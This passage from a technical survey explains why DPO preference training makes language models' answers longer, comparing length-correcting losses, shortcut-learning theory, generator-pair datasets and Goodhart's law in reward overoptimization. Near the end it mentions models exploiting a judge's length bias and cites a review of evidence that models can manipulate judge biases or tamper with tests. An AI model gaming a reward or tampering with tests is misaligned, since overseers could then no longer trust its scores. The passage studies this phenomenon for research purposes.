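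With the penalty, answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. At the same β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on dialogues and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Regularized models trained with a small β wrote answers as long as those of plain DPO models trained at β = 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20 percent on dialogues and 15 percent on summaries. Plain DPO models with different values of β therefore differed in both length and quality, and the penalty allowed a model to improve in quality without writing longer answers.

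The penalty had a much smaller effect when Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback. Plain DPO had lengthened the average answer by less than 10 percent, from the SFT model's 252 tokens to 276, so there was little to correct. The penalty reduced the average to 269 tokens and changed the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, from 6.48 to 6.50. The SFT model had scored 5.92.

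The problem can grow when developers run DPO in rounds, generating new pairs with the latest model each time. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, an iterative run raised the average length of Tulu 2's answers from 372 tokens after ordinary DPO to 400. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of penalty in every round, with the model from the previous round as the reference. The length penalty matters because penalizing drift from the previous model doesn't reduce verbosity that model already has. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that the mix of features in a model's answers, such as conciseness, vividness or tone, moved further from the human preference data with each round. Their remedy assigns each prompt a set of desired features in advance and describes them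 in its instructions. It also reduced length bias, though they hadn't designed it to.

### What the early peak in win rate implies

The win rate of Park and colleagues' regularized run kept improving throughout the two passes over the dialogue data. It ended higher than plain DPO's, with less than 40 percent of the divergence from the reference model and nearly half the answer length. Park and colleagues infer that plain DPO first made answers longer, which raised its win rate with the judge, and then failed to learn the harder features that make an answer good. If they are right, plain DPO peaked early because the easiest feature took up the early part of training, not because the model had learned all it could from the data.

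This inference requires that the win rate measure quality, but GPT-4, the judge, is known to favor longer answers. That bias can't explain the regularized model's advantage, because the regularized model won more often despite writing shorter answers. But the bias may explain most of plain DPO's early peak. In that case, the model's true quality could have risen or fallen during the rest of the run without the win rate reflecting it.

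It also requires divergence to work like a budget that a model can use for length or quality. The divergence in DPO's objective compares the probabilities of whole answers, so it accumulates over tokens. An answer half as long will have about half the divergence even if the model has changed just as much at each token. Adjusting roughly for length, the regularized model's divergence per token was about 80 percent of plain DPO's, a much smaller difference than in total divergence. Other runs support the budget idea better. Across values of α and β, Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between divergence and length, and some regularized models diverged more than plain ones while writing answers of the same length and winning more often.

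The weakest assumption is that the penalty changed only the model's preference for length. As the weights above show, the penalty also changes how much the model learns from each pair, and it slows training on many of them. A model trained for two passes on a small dataset might benefit from slower training for reasons unrelated to length. Assigning the same set of weights to pairs at random, or running plain DPO with a lower learning rate, would help separate the two explanations. The results are also noisy, since with 256 prompts a win rate near 50 percent has a 90 percent confidence interval of about five points on either side. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model size on two fairly small datasets. Plain DPO plausibly learned length first, but the run doesn't show how much of the later stagnation was due to length.

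### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues' correction, SamPO, removes the extra terms from the sum. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, SamPO picks 100 tokens of the chosen answer at random and adds up only their log-ratios:

loss = −log σ( β · Σ_S log-ratio(y_c) − β · Σ_S log-ratio(y_r) )

Each sum runs over the same number of tokens, the length of the shorter answer. A uniform gain of 0.01 per token now adds 1 to both sums, so the margin is zero. The method leaves β on its usual scale and has no penalty to tune. But it discards two-thirds of the longer answer in this example, possibly including the tokens that made it better.

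SamPO prevented the collapse on pairs with shorter chosen answers, raising the average benchmark score from 40.6 to 49.7. This shows that those pairs contained some information about quality that the original run had failed to use. The score only matches the SFT model's, however, so the model gained little on these benchmarks from the shorter chosen answers, even with the corrected loss.

Lu and colleagues also tested SamPO on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with about 480,000 preference pairs. Thirty annotators marked answers to difficult prompts as acceptable or not. They accepted 70 percent of answers from the model before preference training, 72 percent after DPO and 78 percent after SamPO. The largest difference was in logical reasoning, where they accepted 73 percent of answers after DPO and 84 percent after SamPO. Human ratings are better evidence than a model judge's preferences,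 but Lu and colleagues don't report the lengths of these answers.

### Averages in place of sums

The simplest correction divides each answer's sum of log-ratios by its number of tokens. In length-normalized DPO the implicit reward becomes:

R_avg(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log[ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

If the reward is averaged over tokens, a uniform gain of 0.01 per token gives both answers the same reward, and the margin is zero. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits the method to Ahrabian and colleagues and says that it gives shorter answers, more stable training and less sensitivity to settings. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a one-billion-parameter model, describes training with this method at β = 5, on the grounds that a summed reward partly reflects length instead of quality.

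Dividing by length rescales β, so a model trained with β unchanged can move much further from the reference model. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalization to its own variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and notes that normalization effectively reduces β. A comparison that leaves β unchanged therefore tests both the removal of length and a weaker tie to the reference model. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in their averaged version by multiplying each average by the mean length of the two answers. That version still did worse than SamPO on Tulu 2. They attribute this to averaging, which smooths out the differences between tokens.

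Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went further and dropped the reference model as well. SimPO uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the reward and requires the chosen answer to lead by a fixed target γ:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_c|) · log p(y_c | x) − (β / |y_r|) · log p(y_r | x) − γ )

The SimPO paper argues that training should use the model's own probabilities, because the model generates text from them without access to the reference model. Among training pairs in which DPO's implicit reward was higher for the chosen answer, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability in almost half. Reward accuracy can therefore be high while the model assigns higher probability, on average, to the tokens of the rejected answer. DPO's reward measures change from the reference model, which may have favored the rejected answer to begin with.

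SimPO has no reference model, so removing its division by length shows the effect of summing log-probabilities when nothing offsets the sum. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which was close to the SFT model's. DPO's reference model thus removes part of the length effect, because the trained and reference models both give long answers low total probabilities and their ratio cancels much of this. Without the division, the SimPO model also ranked answers wrongly in pairs where the chosen one was shorter. It wrote long, repetitive text, and its answers were 26 percent longer than with the division.

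Length normalization doesn't stop a model from learning to write longer answers when the chosen answers are longer. In the earlier example, DPO halved the chance of stopping at each token, which lowers the log-probability of the end-of-answer marker by 0.69. A 300-token answer spreads that drop over three times as many tokens as a 100-token answer, so the per-token average still favors the longer one. The table gives the reward margin for the same pair under each loss, using β = 20 for length-normalized DPO to match β = 0.1 in the standard loss for answers averaging 200 tokens.

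| Loss | Margin if every token gains 0.01 | Margin if the chance of stopping halves |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 20 | 0 | 0.09 |
| SamPO, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 on average |

R-DPO keeps both margins the same as in plain DPO but adds a penalty term before computing the loss, so this pair pushes the model less toward longer answers. Dividing by length removes the uniform gain but not the model's tendency to stop later, though *Limite 1B* states that it removes the bias. That tendency comes from the pairs, so a developer who wants to remove it has to change them or add an explicit penalty.

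### Win rates and answer lengths compared

Two groups compared these methods on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. A GPT-4 model judges each answer against one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the benchmark adjusts the win rate for the judge's preference for long answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so the scores are useful only for comparing the losses. The percentages in brackets give the average answer length relative to plain DPO.

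| Model and study | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, Meng and colleagues | 15.1 | 17.4 (−10%) | 21.5 (+26%) | not tested |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Meng and colleagues | 26.8 | 27.3 (−1%) | 32.1 (+21%) | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B base, Meng and colleagues | 18.2 | 17.6 (−4%) | 22.0 (+13%) | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues | 40.3 | 41.1 (−2%) | 44.7 (−3%) | not tested |
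| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Lu and colleagues | 23.2 | 27.4 (−11%) | 31.3 (−11%) | 32.0 (−11%) |
| Tulu 2 13B, Lu and colleagues | 15.0 | 13.4 (−33%) | 7.8 (−10%) | 17.6 (−9%) |

R-DPO shortens answers in every row, though often by very little, and its win rate is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than DPO's. SimPO has the highest win rate in all four of Meng and colleagues' comparisons, but its answers are longer than DPO's in three of them. They argue that SimPO still exploits length very little because its length-adjusted win rate is consistently higher than its raw one, but for Mistral 7B Instruct the adjusted rate was lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%. By their measure, SimPO exploits length at least as much as DPO does in that setting, since DPO's adjusted rate was higher than its raw rate in all four comparisons.

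Normalized losses can also produce answers that are too short. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data and measured win rates against the SFT model. Plain DPO won 74 percent with answers averaging 250 tokens, and SamPO won 83 percent with 113 tokens. SimPO won 79 percent with answers of 15 tokens, some of them just "Sure!". Replies like that aren't useful from a chatbot, so the high win rate reflects the judge more than the quality of the model. SimPO has no reference model to keep it near its starting point, and a short stock reply has a high average log-probability. Meng and colleagues warn that a model trained without a reference could in principle reach a low loss while degenerating. On the Reddit summaries, SimPO won only 33 percent. SamPO did best of the four methods there, at 66 percent, but its summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54), so equal token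 counts in the loss don't guarantee shorter text.

Correcting for length didn't prevent the drop in math ability seen after DPO. In Meng and colleagues' tests on a benchmark of grade-school math problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 68.7 before preference training, 49.8 after DPO, 43.9 after R-DPO and 50.7 after SimPO. If a length shortcut had caused the drop, R-DPO and SimPO, which correct for length, should have reduced it.

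The largest difference in the table is between two runs that used the same loss. With DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 40.3 in Meng and colleagues' study and 23.2 in Lu and colleagues', a wider gap than any between two losses for the same model. Differences in how they ran the benchmark can't account for much of it, because Lu and colleagues measured 43.4 for the SimPO model that Meng and colleagues released, close to the published 44.7. Lu and colleagues' own SimPO run scored 31.3. Meng and colleagues had Llama 3 write its own answers to the prompts and used a reward model to choose the best and worst of five, while Lu and colleagues used the answers that came with UltraFeedback. The groups also tuned their settings differently, but the choice of pairs probably mattered more than the choice of loss. None of these corrections affects shortcuts such as headings or a flattering tone, which a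 model can learn from pairs of equal length.

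## Why preference data teach features nobody intended

Changing the loss alters how strongly DPO responds to differences between chosen and rejected answers, but the differences come from the pairs and can be small. Park and colleagues' models learned to double their answer length from dialogues in which the length gap between chosen and rejected answers was only about 0.05 standard deviations. Moya and colleagues use a simplified model to calculate how much weight a feature gets from gaps like this.

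### From average differences to weights

The log-linear model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Let φ be the list of features and θ the change in their weights since the reference model. The reward margin of a pair is then βθ·Δφ, where Δφ is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. With this model, DPO is a logistic regression on feature differences.

The outcome depends mainly on two statistics of the pairs. The vector μ is the average of Δφ, so its entry for length is how much longer the chosen answers are on average. The matrix Σ contains the average products of the entries of Δφ. Its diagonal measures how much each feature differs within pairs, and its other entries, the cross-moments, measure whether two features vary together.

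For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is −β(1 − σ(margin))Δφ. Every margin is zero before training, so the average gradient is −(β/2)μ and the first weight update is proportional to μ. If the chosen answers are longer on average, this update raises the weight on length, even if quality fully explains the labels.

The margins then move away from zero. While they remain small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, with an error below 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1. The average gradient is then approximately:

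−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ

Training reaches an equilibrium when this is zero:

Σθ = (2/β)μ

Through the term with Σ, weight on one feature reduces the gradient on the weights of features correlated with it. Once quality has some weight, for example, the pairs that quality explains have larger margins and contribute less to the gradient on the weight for length.

### Two channels

Suppose there are two features, quality and length, each scaled so that its diagonal entry in Σ is 1. Chosen answers are better by 0.05 and longer by 0.04 on average. The cross-moment is 0.5, so an answer that is one unit better than its rival tends to be half a unit longer. The equilibrium conditions are:

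θ_quality + 0.5 θ_length = (2/β) · 0.05

0.5 θ_quality + θ_length = (2/β) · 0.04

The solution gives quality a weight of (2/β) × 0.04 and length a weight of (2/β) × 0.02. With β = 0.1, these weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so two extra units of length add as much to an answer's implicit reward as one extra unit of quality.

If the chosen answers were longer only because better answers tend to be longer, the length gap would be 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and length would get no weight. The actual gap is 0.04, and length gets weight because of the extra 0.015. The table shows how the weights change with the length gap and the cross-moment. The quality gap is always 0.05, and all weights are in units of 2/β.

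| Length gap | Cross-moment | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.067 | −0.033 |

Moya and colleagues describe two channels by which a shortcut feature gets weight. Mean bias is the effect of the feature's own average gap, and it is the only channel when length and quality are unrelated. Correlation leakage is the effect of the quality gap on the weight for length, through the cross-moment. In the example, mean bias contributes 0.053 and leakage contributes −0.033, for a total of 0.02. Despite its name, leakage lowers the weight on length when the two features are positively correlated and the chosen answers are better.

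In the last row of the table, the chosen answers are no longer than the rejected ones, and leakage gives length a negative weight. Better answers tend to be longer, so if the chosen answers are better but not longer on average, length must count against an answer. Selecting pairs so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length could therefore teach a model to prefer short answers.

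Moya and colleagues prove that a nonzero length gap or a nonzero cross-moment gives length some weight, except when the two channels cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would have probability zero if μ and Σ were picked at random.

### When labels depend only on quality

According to Moya and colleagues, a model trained with DPO can learn shortcuts even when the training objective is correct. But the labels determine μ, so μ and Σ can't take arbitrary values. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to quality, the two channels cancel exactly.

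The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data, it is lowest when the model predicts the true label probabilities, provided the model can represent them. If the log-odds of a label are w times the difference in quality, the best weights are w/β on quality and zero on length, however strongly length and quality are correlated. This solution is unique as long as length sometimes varies independently of quality.

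The linear approximation gives the same answer. For annotators like these, μ is about half of Σ times their weights. If they give quality a weight of 0.1 and length a weight of zero, μ is (0.05, 0.025), which is the third row of the table.

Moya and colleagues state that their theory doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model because it depends only on the statistics of the feature differences. The formula gives the weights for any μ and Σ, but it doesn't show that correct labels produce a μ that gives length any weight. That conclusion needs at least one further condition, and each of their experiments includes one.

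**Annotators respond to length.** In the worked example, annotators would produce μ if they gave quality a weight of 0.08 and length a weight of 0.04. In Moya and colleagues' basic linear experiment, the simulated annotator's choices also depend on all the features, including the shortcut ones. In such cases, the assumption that shortcut features don't affect people's preferences is false, and DPO reproduces a preference that really is in the labels.

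**The model measures quality poorly.** Suppose annotators respond only to true quality, but the model's quality feature is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance. The quality entry on the diagonal of Σ rises from 1 to 2, while μ remains (0.05, 0.025). The weights become 0.021 for quality and 0.014 for length, even though annotators ignored length. The result of the simulation described earlier has the same cause, since the reward model there had only a noisy measure of content.

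This condition probably holds for most language models. A model can tell how long an answer is from its position in the text, but judging whether a proof is correct takes much more computation. Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment is an extreme version. Each pair has a hidden quality difference that determines the label. There are ten intended features, each with noise as large as the variation in quality, and several shortcut features, one of them nearly noiseless. With the listed settings, averaging the ten intended features would measure quality with an error of about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with less than 0.03 for the nearly noiseless shortcut, so any good predictor of the labels would rely heavily on that shortcut. A fixed random network mixes all the features before the trained network receives them, so the trained network has to learn to separate them.

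**Training stops early.** The first update is proportional to μ, so with μ = (0.05, 0.025), length initially gains half as much weight as quality. Under gradient descent with small steps, the weight on length peaks at 0.0096 when the weight on quality is 0.031, so a model that stops there gives length nearly a third as much weight as quality. With further training, the weight on length falls to 0.005 when the weight on quality reaches 0.044, and approaches zero as the weight on quality approaches 0.05. Limiting the total size of the weights has a similar effect to stopping early, because it favors spreading weight across correlated features.

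Moya and colleagues got a result that fits this account. They generated labels from the intended features alone, included shortcut features correlated with the intended ones, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps. The weight on the shortcut features rose above the level their formula predicted, then drifted down but ended above that level. They attribute the discrepancy to margins too large for the linear approximation. But the Bradley–Terry argument also predicts a rise followed by a decline in a run that hasn't finished. Continuing the run would show whether the weight falls to the small value expected from sampling noise.

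DPO runs on language models are often short, and developers may stop them when a win rate peaks. Early stopping could therefore matter in practice, although it's unclear how closely large networks follow these equations during training.

**The labels follow another rule.** Moya and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. The labels always favored the better hotel according to a formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size and number of employees, closely tracked the formula in the training data. The model chose the better hotel 92 percent of the time on test pairs where this relationship held, 74 percent when the irrelevant attributes were unrelated to quality, and 64 percent when the relationship was reversed.

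These labels contain no noise, so once the model ranks every pair correctly, larger weights always reduce the loss, and no finite optimum exists at which the irrelevant attributes would have zero weight. The model also trained for only one pass, so it may have stopped early. The experiment shows that DPO can teach a choice based on irrelevant facts, but it doesn't directly show that DPO teaches a style of writing, because the attributes describe hotels in the prompt, not the wording of the model's answers.

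In an experiment with a linear reward model, Moya and colleagues used comparisons in which one intended feature and the shortcut always changed together. Any division of weight between the two therefore fits the data equally well. Gradient descent starting from zero gives them equal weight, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

Models can learn shortcuts from correct labels, but a correlation between length and quality isn't enough to cause this. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, longer training might help a model whose training stopped too early, but not one that can't measure quality well.

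### More data from the same source

Moya and colleagues divide the performance lost in a new setting into two parts. The first comes from estimating the weights with a limited number of pairs, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The second comes from the difference between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new setting. More pairs from the same source don't reduce this second part, because they lead to the same weights.

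In the worked example, the average reward margin is 0.0056. If the better answers in a new setting were 0.04 shorter instead of 0.04 longer, the margin would fall to 0.0024. Even an unlimited supply of the original pairs would not change either number.

The neural-network experiment gave the same result. Moya and colleagues increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs and tested each network on pairs in which the shortcut features pointed to the worse answer. At every size, the networks picked the worse answer about 75 percent of the time. Because the number of passes over the data was fixed, the networks with the most data also took about 60 times as many training steps as those with the least, so insufficient training is unlikely to explain the result.

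A linear experiment with 200 to 50,000 pairs gave a similar curve. Accuracy rose slightly on pairs like those in training but leveled off just below chance when the shortcut features reversed. The labels depended only on the intended features, so an unrestricted model with enough data should have ignored the shortcuts. But Moya and colleagues capped the total size of the weights, which can leave some weight on correlated features. The cap alone may not explain the result, because a capped model would still beat chance after the reversal if all the features had equal variance. The shortcut features may also have varied more widely than the intended ones.

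These experiments used synthetic features and very small models. They show that collecting more pairs can fail to remove a shortcut when the shortcut predicts the labels better than the model's measure of quality does. Larger preference datasets could still help a language model, particularly if the new pairs come from other sources. Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which the section on training data covers.

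### Learning from the difference between two models

In many preference datasets, the labels aren't based on the quality of individual answers. When developers pair a large model's answers with a small model's and always choose the large model's, the label records which model wrote the answer. Any habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label, even when the two answers are equally good, so the Bradley–Terry condition fails by construction.

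Geng and colleagues give the main argument for using such pairs anyway. Their delta learning hypothesis is that preference training can improve a model beyond the quality of the chosen answers, because the model learns from the difference within each pair. This can work even when the chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes, and SFT on them would not help or would make the model worse.

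The first test of this hypothesis used a version of UltraFeedback that excluded answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. A second test paired the 8B model's own answers with those of the 3B model. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average to 64.3, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. These changes are small, but reversing the labels reversed the effect, as the hypothesis predicts.

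In Moya and colleagues' model, the hypothesis follows from the first update, which depends on μ and not on how good either answer is. But μ includes every difference between the answers, so the loss treats the extra bold heading in Geng and colleagues' toy experiment, described earlier, just like a difference in accuracy. Geng and colleagues allow for some noise, since the smaller model will sometimes write the better answer. These errors partly cancel over many pairs, but a consistent difference in style does not.

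### A fixed pair of generators

Curci and colleagues derive how well a single style feature predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's answers that contain the feature, such as a bulleted list, and p_r the share for the smaller model. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, is correct with probability:

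accuracy = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the larger model uses bullets in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 20 percent, the classifier is right 80 percent of the time. Only the chosen answer has bullets in 64 percent of pairs, and the classifier gets all of these right. Both or neither of the answers have bullets in another 32 percent, and the classifier guesses correctly in half of these. Curci and colleagues assume that the two answers are independent given the prompt, but the formula holds without this assumption because the difference between the shares of the two kinds of mismatched pair always equals p_c − p_r.

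Averages can hide these gaps. Suppose the larger model uses bullets 60 percentage points more often in math answers and 60 points less often in coding answers. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the overall gap is zero and the feature looks harmless. But a model can tell a math prompt from a coding prompt, so it can learn a rule for each that is right 80 percent of the time. Checking for shortcuts therefore requires measuring the gap separately for each kind of prompt.

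Curci and colleagues tested the effect on training in the experiment described earlier, in which two models rewrote all the answers in a judged dataset. When Qwen3 4B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B all the rejected ones, all six trained models did worse than with the original data. Three did worse than they had before DPO.

They repeated the test with four other pairs of generators, on four of the six models (Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B) and on OLMo 2 1B. The table gives the length difference in each dataset and the average change in benchmark score, in percentage points.

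| Source of the pairs (chosen over rejected) | Chosen answer longer | Median difference, characters | Change, four models | Change, OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a judge | 55% | 64 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
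| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

Length is an obvious shortcut in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where picking the longer answer would be right more than 80 percent of the time. Length can't explain the poor results from the OLMo pairs, which have almost no length gap. Across the five generator pairs, the length gap has no consistent relation to the benchmark results. Curci and colleagues also used length-normalized DPO, which removes part of the length effect.

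They therefore looked for other differences in style. For answers to grade-school math problems, they recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final answer, but not length. They then trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using only these features. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83 percent for an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias and 100 percent for another pair. They kept answers to the same prompt together when splitting the data, so the classifier was not tested on prompts it had seen in training.

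This shows that a shortcut was available in the math answers but not that the trained models used it. The evidence that they did is indirect. The two-model data gave higher reward accuracy without larger benchmark gains, which Curci and colleagues interpret as the models exploiting style. They assume the quality difference within pairs was the same in both kinds of data, but it may not have been, because they replaced the answers.

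Another explanation is that the mistakes of a 0.6-billion-parameter model are easy to recognize. A model could then order nearly every pair by real quality but learn little from doing so. Its higher reward accuracy would be genuine, but its benchmark scores would not change. Testing this would require rewriting the answers in a common style, or giving trained models pairs in which style and quality conflict. Curci and colleagues didn't intervene on the style features during training because they considered it impractical to list and control them across such varied prompts.

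Curci and colleagues also searched a lower range of learning rates for most runs with the two-model data, because the highest rate used for the original data often caused large drops in performance in these runs. They see this sensitivity as further evidence that the data behave differently. But lower rates also change a model less, which could account for some of the missing gains.

### Adding more generators

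If consistent differences between two models cause the problem, having many models write the answers should reduce it. A feature more common in the chosen answers from one pair of models may be more common in the rejected answers from another. Curci and colleagues' formula then uses the average gap over all pairs of models instead of the gap for a single pair. If half the data came from pairs with a gap of +0.6 and half from pairs with a gap of −0.4, the average gap would be 0.1, and the classifier's accuracy would be 55 percent.

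Curci and colleagues tested this without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on instruction following, math and coding. For each prompt, they drew one model from each of two random tiers and used the higher-tier model's answer as the chosen one. The table compares the average benchmark change, in percentage points, with the results from a single pair and from the original data.

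| Trained model | Single pair of generators, average of five | Nine generators, no judge | Original data with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.6 | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.8 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.2 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Using more generators helped three of the four models, but those three still gained at most about half as much as they did from the original data. Most of the improvement was in instruction following, where Qwen1.5 4B went from no gain to a 9.1-point gain. The same model's score on grade-school math fell by 3.1 points, so the new data did not simply give it a better signal about general quality.

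Besides the number of generators, the experiment also changed their quality and how they were sorted into tiers, which was by benchmark scores instead of size. Three of the benchmarks used for sorting are also among the seven used for evaluation. Curci and colleagues point out that no test questions entered the training data, which rules out ordinary leakage. But sorting by these scores probably produces pairs that differ in the skills the benchmarks measure, which could explain some of the gain. The results are consistent with a benefit from diversity but don't isolate it.

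Mixing generators also can't remove a style difference that accompanies quality across all models. If stronger models generally write longer answers, the chosen answers will be longer no matter how many models contribute. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for future work. In the log-linear model, a length gap that quality fully explains would be harmless for a model that measured quality well and was trained to the optimum. A model that measures quality poorly would still learn from that gap to prefer longer answers.

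## Goodhart's law when the reward is implicit in the model

If the better answers in a preference dataset tend to be longer, a model that moves toward longer answers will often improve at first. Further training can keep adding length after quality stops improving. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

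### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and the proxy measure that someone optimizes in its place.

The regressional variant arises when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Choosing the highest scorer then also selects for favorable noise, so the result is worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller people tend to be better at the game, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. In the same way, selecting for longer answers will favor some that are long for reasons unrelated to quality.

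In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimization can also push the proxy into a range where its old relationship to quality no longer holds. Among answers of 20 to 150 tokens, the longer ones may be better, while at 600 tokens extra length may add nothing or do harm. A model that learned the relationship from short answers has no data on where it ends.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, changing the proxy directly doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher who raises test scores by editing the records doesn't teach the students anything. Similarly, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

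The adversarial variant requires a second agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as its example of both extremal and causal Goodhart, and length fits both well. Length bias can arise without adversarial Goodhart. Gradient descent raises the weight on length because length predicts the labels, as it would in a logistic regression with two inputs.

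Gao and colleagues set aside the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law because their models were too weak for it, a reason that is less convincing now. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models can manipulate a judge's biases or tamper with tests. But it classes verbosity under the first of four escalating levels, in which training amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores. Long answers after DPO are therefore not evidence that a model is trying to deceive anyone.

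### Overoptimizing a learned reward model

Gao and colleagues studied the older pipeline, which uses a separate reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

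They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold = d · (a − b · d)

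reinforcement learning: gold = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores declined less.

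Regressional noise can't explain the decline if the noise is normally distributed. In that case, each unit gained on the proxy raises the goal by Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)) on average. With equal variances, the goal rises half as much as the proxy and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant.

Heavy-tailed noise could also make quality decline. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, in which the score is the goal plus an error. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, then among the highest-scoring options, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. So if quality rises and then falls, thin-tailed noise can't be the only problem, but the decline doesn't prove that the proxy failed because it left its training range.

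### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The three methods apply different losses to the same reward margin. IPO uses a squared loss that pulls the margin toward a fixed value, and SLiC uses a hinge loss that stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each combination of loss and size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

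With all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as the model diverged from the reference model. Runs that were weakly constrained to stay close to the reference model often reached their highest win rate after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence grew. Win rates for the 1-billion-parameter models began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

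Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a parabola in the divergence. But a parabola in the square root of the divergence fit about as well as the formula, so the fit supports a rise and fall in win rate but doesn't show that the cause is the same as in the older pipeline.

These models are small and old, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) still treats the problem as well known and tests a remedy on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

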